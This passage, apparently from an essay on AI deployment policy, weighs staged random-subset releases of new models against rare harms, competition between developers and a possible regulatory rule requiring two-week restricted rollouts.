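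This would work only if somebody asked users about their friendships and those with problems were as likely to answer as the others. The company would also have to keep the two groups apart for long enough, possibly several months. Consent is another difficulty, because people might reasonably object to serving as the test group for a model that could harm them. The same objection applies equally to the A/B tests that companies already run.

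Random selection doesn't help much with rare harms. One per cent of a service with a billion conversations a day is ten million conversations a day, and at that level of use the harm in the earlier example took 100 days to produce five reports. Staged release is therefore best at revealing common harms that are hard to separate from ordinary misfortune, which incident reports are worst at revealing. For rare and distinctive harms, the main benefit of a small release is that fewer people are exposed each week while the flaw goes unnoticed.

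### When rivals do not wait

None of these economic models includes a race between rival AI developers. Gans models a planner who decides for everyone, while Guerreiro and colleagues and Koh and Sanguanmoo each model a single developer. Acemoglu and Lensman include many firms, but these adopt the technology rather than compete to develop it. In these models, the only downside of delay is that people go without the technology's benefits while they wait.

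A real company can also lose customers. A model typically leads in capability for seven weeks, and a four-week restricted release would use up more than half of that time. If customers moved to a competitor that had tested its model less carefully, the delay could increase total harm. A company that expects to lose customers will shorten the restricted period or choose early customers for their commercial value.

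A rule that applied to every leading developer would remove part of this penalty. A regulator could require companies to release each new model to a random 1% of users for two weeks, then let them widen access automatically unless the data crossed a limit agreed in advance. Companies could plan around a fixed period, and officials would have to act promptly or let the release continue. The regulator could extend the period for a model with a new kind of capability, such as acting without a user's prompt, because records from older models provide little evidence about its risks.

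Developers outside the regulator's reach would still gain from the delay, particularly if customers could easily use their models instead. This is a stronger objection to a year-long restriction than to a two-week one. The objection is also weaker for a large market such as the EU, which can apply the same rule to any foreign company that wants to sell there.
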